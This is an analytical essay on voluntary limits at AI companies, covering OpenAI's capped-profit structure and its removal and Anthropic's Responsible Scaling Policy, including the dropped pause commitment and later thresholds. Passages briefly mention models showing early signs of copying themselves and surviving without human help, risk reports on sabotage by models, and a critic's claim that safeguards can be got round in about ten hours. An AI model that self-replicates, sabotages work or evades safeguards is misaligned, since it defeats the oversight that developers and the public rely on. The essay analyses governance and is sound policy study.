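To keep people from deciding their own payouts, the 2019 rules also let only a minority of the nonprofit's directors hold a financial interest in the company, and barred those directors from voting on payouts. But OpenAI said in the announcement that it might update the structure "as the world changes". In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a blog post drafted the day after the announcement, Irpan (2020) asked how anyone could know that the 100x cap would not later become 1,000x.

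Investors and employees had no reason to resist a higher cap, since they would gain from it. The nonprofit would lose money, but its board also controlled the company. The cap was therefore close to a unilateral limit, apart from oversight by state charity regulators.

### Reports of a rising cap

Press accounts suggest that OpenAI loosened the cap long before removing it. In January 2023 The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) relayed a report by The Information that payouts to investors could grow by 20% a year instead of stopping at a fixed amount. That November, The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023) reported that a rule change would raise the 100-fold cap by 20% a year from 2025. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, complained that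 the company had still not disclosed the details of its caps.

If the increase compounds annually, the cap after n years is 100 × 1.2ⁿ. The table shows two stakes, each initially worth 50 times the original investment, or half the cap.

| Years | Cap | Stake growing 15% a year | Stake growing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 249 | 101 | 186 |
| 10 | 619 | 202 | 689 |

The slower stake quadruples in ten years but falls from half of the cap to a third. The faster one reaches the cap in the ninth year. A stake growing at exactly 20% a year would stay at half. No company can grow by 20% a year forever without outgrowing the world economy, so an investor who didn't hit the cap during the years of rapid growth would probably never hit it.

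There is a reasonable case for some increase in the cap. OpenAI was years away from making a profit, and a rising cap compensates investors for waiting. An investor who could earn 20% a year elsewhere would value $249 in five years the same as $100 today. But the nonprofit would be waiting too, and its claim would shrink with each year of delay.

### What the cap cost investors

When OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, the investment research firm Sacra estimated that the earliest investors had made 86 times their money on paper. The estimate seems to ignore dilution, the shrinking of existing stakes when a company issues new shares. By October 2025, buyers were valuing OpenAI at about $500 billion. At that price, the first investors would have passed 100 times their money unless dilution had shrunk their stakes by more than four fifths.

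In OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft received a 27% stake, which Fortune valued at about $135 billion. That is well above the $92 billion it could have made under the terms reported in 2023, even after adding back its original $13 billion and a year's increase of 20%. On these figures, the cap would already have cost Microsoft money if OpenAI had ever earned enough to pay out what buyers thought it was worth.

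OpenAI gave a different reason for wanting change, saying in December 2024 that its unusual structure was making it harder to raise money (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, says that many potential investors had declined to invest because OpenAI couldn't offer ordinary, easily understood shares. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI could not keep up, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI.

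Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in May 2025 that the capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This is an odd argument for removing the cap, because if competition holds profits down, investors will never reach the cap and it costs them nothing. The argument is easier to defend as a complaint about complexity, since a stake with its own negotiated limit on returns is hard to value and sell. But investors were also betting on the small chance of an enormous success, which is the outcome the cap was designed for.

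Investors who supplied $6.6 billion in late 2024 could treat the money as debt unless OpenAI restructured into a more conventional company without profit caps, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. The Daily Upside reports that a $30 billion investment by the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank also depended on the restructuring. By accepting such terms, OpenAI exposed itself to a financial penalty for keeping the cap it had earlier promised.

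OpenAI's cap protected the public at the investors' expense, so each new round of fundraising gave the company another reason to remove it. The English crown's need for money after 1688 instead strengthened the limits on its power, because those limits protected its lenders.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the for-profit company run the business on its own, while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, were already reviewing the plan. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity.

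The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, for OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. Former employees and charities had also campaigned for this outcome. OpenAI completed the revised plan on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. All capped claims became ordinary shares.

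| | From 2019 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Unlimited |
| Profits above the caps | All to the nonprofit | Shared among all shareholders |
| Nonprofit's own stake | About 2%, by a 2023 report | 26%, plus a right to more |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the whole business | Appoints and can remove directors, and can block unsafe releases |
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | In safety and security decisions |

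The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the concessions. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. OpenAI must report publicly on its progress every year, and the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's mission or control. OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's written consent, so it no longer controls this part of its new limits alone.

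The agreement does not preserve a cap on returns. Instead, California made its consent conditional on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit, and Delaware hired an investment bank to examine the terms. The two states in effect treated the cap as property that the nonprofit could exchange for something of equal value. This fits Schelling's warning that a forfeit owed to another party can be renegotiated with that party. Here the same board controlled both the charity that held the claim and the company seeking to remove it, so an outside check on the price was especially important.

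### Whether 26% was a fair price

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a set price. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant will bring it "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes and whether the reported 20% escalator was real. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi cites financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps added up to about $272 billion. The table compares what the nonprofit would get if OpenAI paid its owners everything it will ever pay them at once, ten years after the restructuring. It leaves out the nonprofit's old 2% stake, the warrant and any dilution. The third column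 assumes that every cap would have risen by 20% a year.

| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit under fixed caps | Nonprofit under rising caps | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The 26% stake is better for the nonprofit than fixed caps only if the total stays below about $370 billion, but it is better than the rising caps up to about $2.3 trillion. If the press reports were right, the earlier loosening had already removed much of the cap's value, and the restructuring looks less generous to investors than its critics suggest. Either way, the nonprofit gave up the most in the event of extreme success, which is what the founders had designed the cap for.

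In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, stresses that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and that its stake will grow with the company. This is an advantage, since a claim on profits above the caps might have paid nothing for decades.

Not For Private Gain calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It argues that unless the shares and the warrant together match the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up, the public has lost money that OpenAI had promised it. It also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for rapid growth, which could bias its safety committee toward releasing models. Zvi criticizes the outcome much more harshly.

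Critics also doubt how much control the nonprofit kept. When the deal closed, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after nearly all the employees supported him. The nonprofit's new formal safety powers are stronger than any a minority shareholder would have, but they depend on directors being willing to use them against a company they also help to run.

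The legal scholar Gad Weiss doubts that the cap was worth defending. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that unusual structures may drive away money needed for safe innovation, and that investors can easily get around profit caps, especially if they want something other than a financial return. Microsoft, for example, also gained access to OpenAI's technology and a large customer for its cloud computing, and the cap limited neither benefit. This is a good reason to have expected less from the cap, but some investors had insisted on its removal, which suggests that it did constrain them.

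### Raised, then removed

If the reports of the escalator are accurate, the cap failed in both ways that a self-imposed limit can. OpenAI first let it rise, so that many stakes would never have reached it, and then removed it altogether at about the time the company's valuation had made it expensive for investors. The reported escalator evidently did not satisfy them, perhaps because Microsoft and other later investors had started with much lower caps.

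Removing the cap took about ten months from the first proposal, and OpenAI gave the nonprofit a larger stake than the roughly $30 billion that journalists had reported in January 2025. Some of that difference reflects OpenAI's rising valuation, but the nonprofit's share also grew to 26%, from somewhere between 9% and 19%. The attorneys general probably deserve some credit for the larger stake, although nobody outside the negotiations can say how much. An ordinary company could have dropped a similar promise without compensating anyone.

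SoftBank completed its investment two months after the restructuring, and by April 2026 OpenAI had raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. This supports the company's claim that investors wanted ordinary shares, but its revenue was also growing quickly, so it might have raised a large sum even with the caps in place. A court dismissed a $150 billion lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had challenged its shift toward profit.

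The Foundation held about $167 billion in shares and share rights at the end of 2025, which made it the largest charity in the United States. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting *The New York Times*, reports that it gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of its holdings. It had held the shares for only two months when the year ended, and it has since hired more staff.

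Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. Bringing back the cap would now limit the returns of shareholders who paid for unlimited ones, and they would have far more power to object than the public had when it lost its claim to returns above the cap.

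## Anthropic's commitment to pause development

In September 2023, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when it was a much larger company. It needed only its own board's approval to do so, whereas OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general before it could remove its cap on investors' returns.

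### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covered catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company's models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

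Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect it well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal it. Before releasing the model, the company had to have world-class experts try, and fail, to get dangerous help from it. If the safeguards weren't ready, training would stop until they were.

To catch a dangerous model early, Anthropic planned to run tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing power behind a model that also counts better training methods. The tests were meant to set off an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that level were 600 units, the alarm would go off at 100. A model that just passed at 99 units would be tested again at 396 and set off the alarm well before reaching 600. The company would then stop training and investigate, unless the safeguards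 were already in place. It could resume only after finishing the safeguards, or after showing that the test was too sensitive and writing a better one.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own models to do so.

Changes to the policy required "approval by the board of directors, following consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust", a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. The board didn't need the trust's consent, so the pause was a unilateral limit. Parfit's young Russian, by contrast, could not revoke his gift unless his wife agreed. The pause also had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic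 would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, calls the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

### The safeguards that Anthropic built

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards for the relevant models because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, though it had no proof that the models were dangerous.

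Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy. He explains that the safeguards needed work from many departments with other priorities, and that a public goal gave them all a reason to cooperate. Engineers had to build filters into the products and keep them cheap to run, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked.

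Karnofsky is an interested witness, but he also says he is unsure whether the results justified the effort. A critic who replied to him estimated that someone could still get round the protections on almost any company's model with about ten hours' work. (The critic admitted to having spent only about five hours on the question.)

Anthropic (2026) reports that it could implement the level 3 safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost. The policy thus led the company to do inconvenient work, but its published log of updates records no pause in training, which would have been a much harder test of the policy.

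Meanwhile Anthropic kept revising the policy.

| Version | Date | Main changes to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer gaps between tests; early signs of autonomy no longer trigger level 3; wider escape clause |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds, but no more promise to define each level's successor in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
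| 3.0 | February 2026 | No commitment to pause; public goals and risk reports instead |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; the trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |

Most of these changes had respectable reasons. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days late. It responded partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushing made the tests worse. It excluded sophisticated insiders in the same month that it activated the safeguards, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model and that misuse would more likely come through tricks that worked on released models. Still, whenever the company found a requirement hard to meet, it also decided whether the requirement was worth keeping.

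The escape clause changed more than the table shows. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, traces how the clause widened. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer, even an ordinary competitor, was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

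### Why the company dropped the pause

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to maintain its level 3 protections. The stricter safeguards for more capable models are now recommendations to everyone, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following them alone.

Anthropic's main reason is that rivals would not stop. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time its models became dangerous, but found that they had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness.

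The thresholds also proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the models were safe. But passing such tests doesn't show that a model would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models would. The results were unclear, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

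Finally, no company could meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

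Karnofsky adds that a threshold with serious consequences distorts the judgement of whoever decides whether it has been crossed. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure before the decisions became harder.

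He has also come to believe that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. They are useful when they make it harder to do the wrong thing later, but a badly designed one gets in the way of doing the right thing. He thinks a company should perhaps pause alone in some circumstances, for instance to raise an alarm, but he doubts anyone can define those circumstances in advance, because so much depends on the politics and evidence at the time. Designers of debt limits face a similar choice between commitment and flexibility.

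Karnofsky presents the change as the correction of design flaws, but those flaws became expensive as the company grew more powerful. Unlike a rising limit, the 2023 policy demanded stricter safeguards as the models became more capable, and more capable models are also worth more money. A pause would therefore have been most likely when the company had most to lose from it. Undoing the promise, by contrast, mainly took internal effort and damaged trust in the company. Karnofsky denies that the company could revise the policy at any time, since he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. But nobody outside the company could block the change, and Anthropic didn't have to compensate anyone the way OpenAI compensated its nonprofit.

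### Whether it was ever a commitment

Many critics objected to how the company had talked about the old policy. One wrote in a comment under Karnofsky's post that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses, and that people should hold Anthropic to it. The same critic had told employees that the company could not protect its models from state-backed hackers and would end up changing the requirement to do so, but they dismissed the warning.

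Other critics said that people had chosen careers believing that Anthropic would pause. They argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it wants. An employee whom critics had quoted replied that he had said only that the policy was clear about when it required a pause, not that it would never change.

Karnofsky points out that the policy always allowed revisions. METR's first article on such policies also suggested an escape clause, in case careful developers slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead. Karnofsky says he never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal. He wanted the policies to make companies build safeguards and to give lawmakers tested practices to copy. He accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. He concedes that some people probably relied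 on it, though he has seen few specific examples.

METR's suggested clause does not quite fit what happened, because Anthropic rewrote its policy before it needed the clause. A company using the clause was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using it and that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky thinks using it would have alarmed nobody and would have taught other companies that they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. He prefers an early revision on principle, but a rival looking for an excuse could learn the same lesson from that.

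The critics have the stronger argument about what Anthropic led people to expect, because it had singled out the pause in a statement to a government and its first escape clause was very narrow. But a promise can be worth something even if its maker can rewrite it. Fear of embarrassment helped get the level 3 safeguards built, though it wasn't enough to hold the company to the pause when keeping that promise might have meant losing its place among the leading developers.

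Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In their view, it could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option. They worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken them without becoming more open in return. They also think Anthropic could have made some firm promises without much burden, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

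The company now publishes those goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and calls them public targets, not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one of them in October, almost three months early. Anthropic had chosen both the goal and the deadline. It built an automated system to look for ways around its filters and compared it, by a standard it also chose, with the outsiders it pays to do the same work.

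### The threshold arrives

On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required the company to argue in detail that it had dealt with the dangers. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept a higher one, though Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

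The higher threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version of July 2026, the company will consider it met if it observes or expects AI to improve at twice the normal rate, and if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. (Models that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost would also meet it.)

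In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it extensive private data. METR agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He calls the situation grim and remarks that the companies could still choose to stop.

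Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain about this.

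Karnofsky had feared that under the old policy, a declaration like this would force a pause. Under the new one, Anthropic must pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, and get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. The policy doesn't require a slower pace, although Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, says the founders told investors that safe development might require one.

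Karnofsky and his critics can both claim support from this episode. Karnofsky can point out that Anthropic declared a threshold met based on a forecast, which it would have been much more reluctant to do if the declaration had stopped its training. However, Anthropic had other reasons to be open, since METR had just published its doubts and a company selling shares has legal reasons not to hide such things from investors. The critics can point out that Anthropic removed the limit nine months before it might have had to obey it. But the definition of the threshold changed during those months, so nobody can be sure that the old policy would have required a pause in November.

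### Promises that depend on rivals

The new policy still includes some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
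| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, needs nine months to make its model safe, and considers any lead over two months significant. If its rivals keep up their pace, the promise to delay expires after four months, with five months of safety work left. Anthropic also decides what counts as significant and whether it still has such a lead.

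The promise to match competitors applies only if all of them are safe. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the promise has an 80% chance of applying with one competitor and a 41% chance with four. Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause.

A simple game shows when conditional promises can work. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to wait until a powerful model is safe or to race ahead. A's payoff is listed first.

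| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| A races | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 4 each, although both would prefer the 8 they would each get if both waited. If A made an unconditional promise to wait, B would race and leave A with 1.

Now suppose that each promises to wait as long as the other does, and to race if it catches the other racing. Let q be the chance that A catches B early enough to respond. If B races in secret, it gets 4 when A catches it and 10 otherwise, for an average of 10 − 6q. Waiting brings it 8, so B keeps its promise if q is at least a third. More generally, if racing undetected is worth R, B keeps its promise while

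q ≥ (R − 8) / (R − 4).

| Value of racing undetected | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 40 | 89% |

As the prize grows, the companies have to watch each other more closely to keep the same agreement. The monitoring must also be mutual. If A can watch B but B can't watch A, A can safely race and get 10 instead of 8. B can foresee this, so it races too.

What the companies do by default, without evidence about each other, also matters. Suppose both are already racing, and each has promised to wait once it has strong evidence that the other is waiting. Neither will ever see such evidence, so both can race forever without breaking their promises. If both had started by waiting, and had promised to race only on evidence that the other was racing, they could have waited forever. Williams and Freund describe a similar shift in Anthropic's policy. The old version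 started from strong safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which the company will raise if competitors do better or if it has a clear lead.

Karnofsky defends the new starting point by noting that companies know little about one another's safeguards, or even about the abilities of models that a rival uses only internally. A promise to pause even without evidence that competitors were safe could commit Anthropic to a major sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea. He sees the conditional promises mainly as a signal of intentions. He also doubts that the present race resembles this game, because some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. For example, if B got 9 rather than 4 when both raced, it would race even if A was certain to catch it.

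Outside reviewers could make each company easier to observe without opening its files to competitors, but METR's investigation shows that this is hard. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who concedes that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have exposed commercial secrets and helped others go faster.

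### The White House commitments

Other voluntary promises by AI companies have also been hard to check. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into specific criteria and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

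These scores don't show that the companies broke nearly half of their promises, because a company that protects its models well but says nothing about it gets no credit, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. The commitments were also vague, so the researchers had to decide how a company could meet them, and some were better suited to companies that build their own frontier models than to companies that mostly use other people's. But a rival deciding whether to trust a conditional promise has little more to go on than public disclosures, and from those it could have confirmed almost nothing about how most of these companies protected their model weights.

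### Asking for a law

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began to argue that governments should control the pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require the leading developers to undergo risk assessments and outside testing, and to host evaluators with much the same access as employees. The government could block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

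The proposal answers one of Williams and Freund's criticisms, that Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone if it believes no company can safely stop alone. A law could remove Anthropic's main reason for abandoning the pause, because competitors would have to stop too. In the game, if a regulator fined companies more than 3 for racing, each would do better to wait whatever the other did, and neither would have to watch the other. But the regulator would need the evaluators to detect racing.

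As first steps, Anthropic has unilaterally promised to admit such evaluators and begun working with them. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but this promise is also unilateral and has no stated threshold.

Congress has not passed such a law. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so Amodei wants talks with China on AI safety, along with continued export controls. If Congress did act, Anthropic could later lobby to loosen the rules, with more money than it had in 2023. But it would have to persuade legislators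 with no stake in the company, whereas in February 2026 it had to persuade only its own board.
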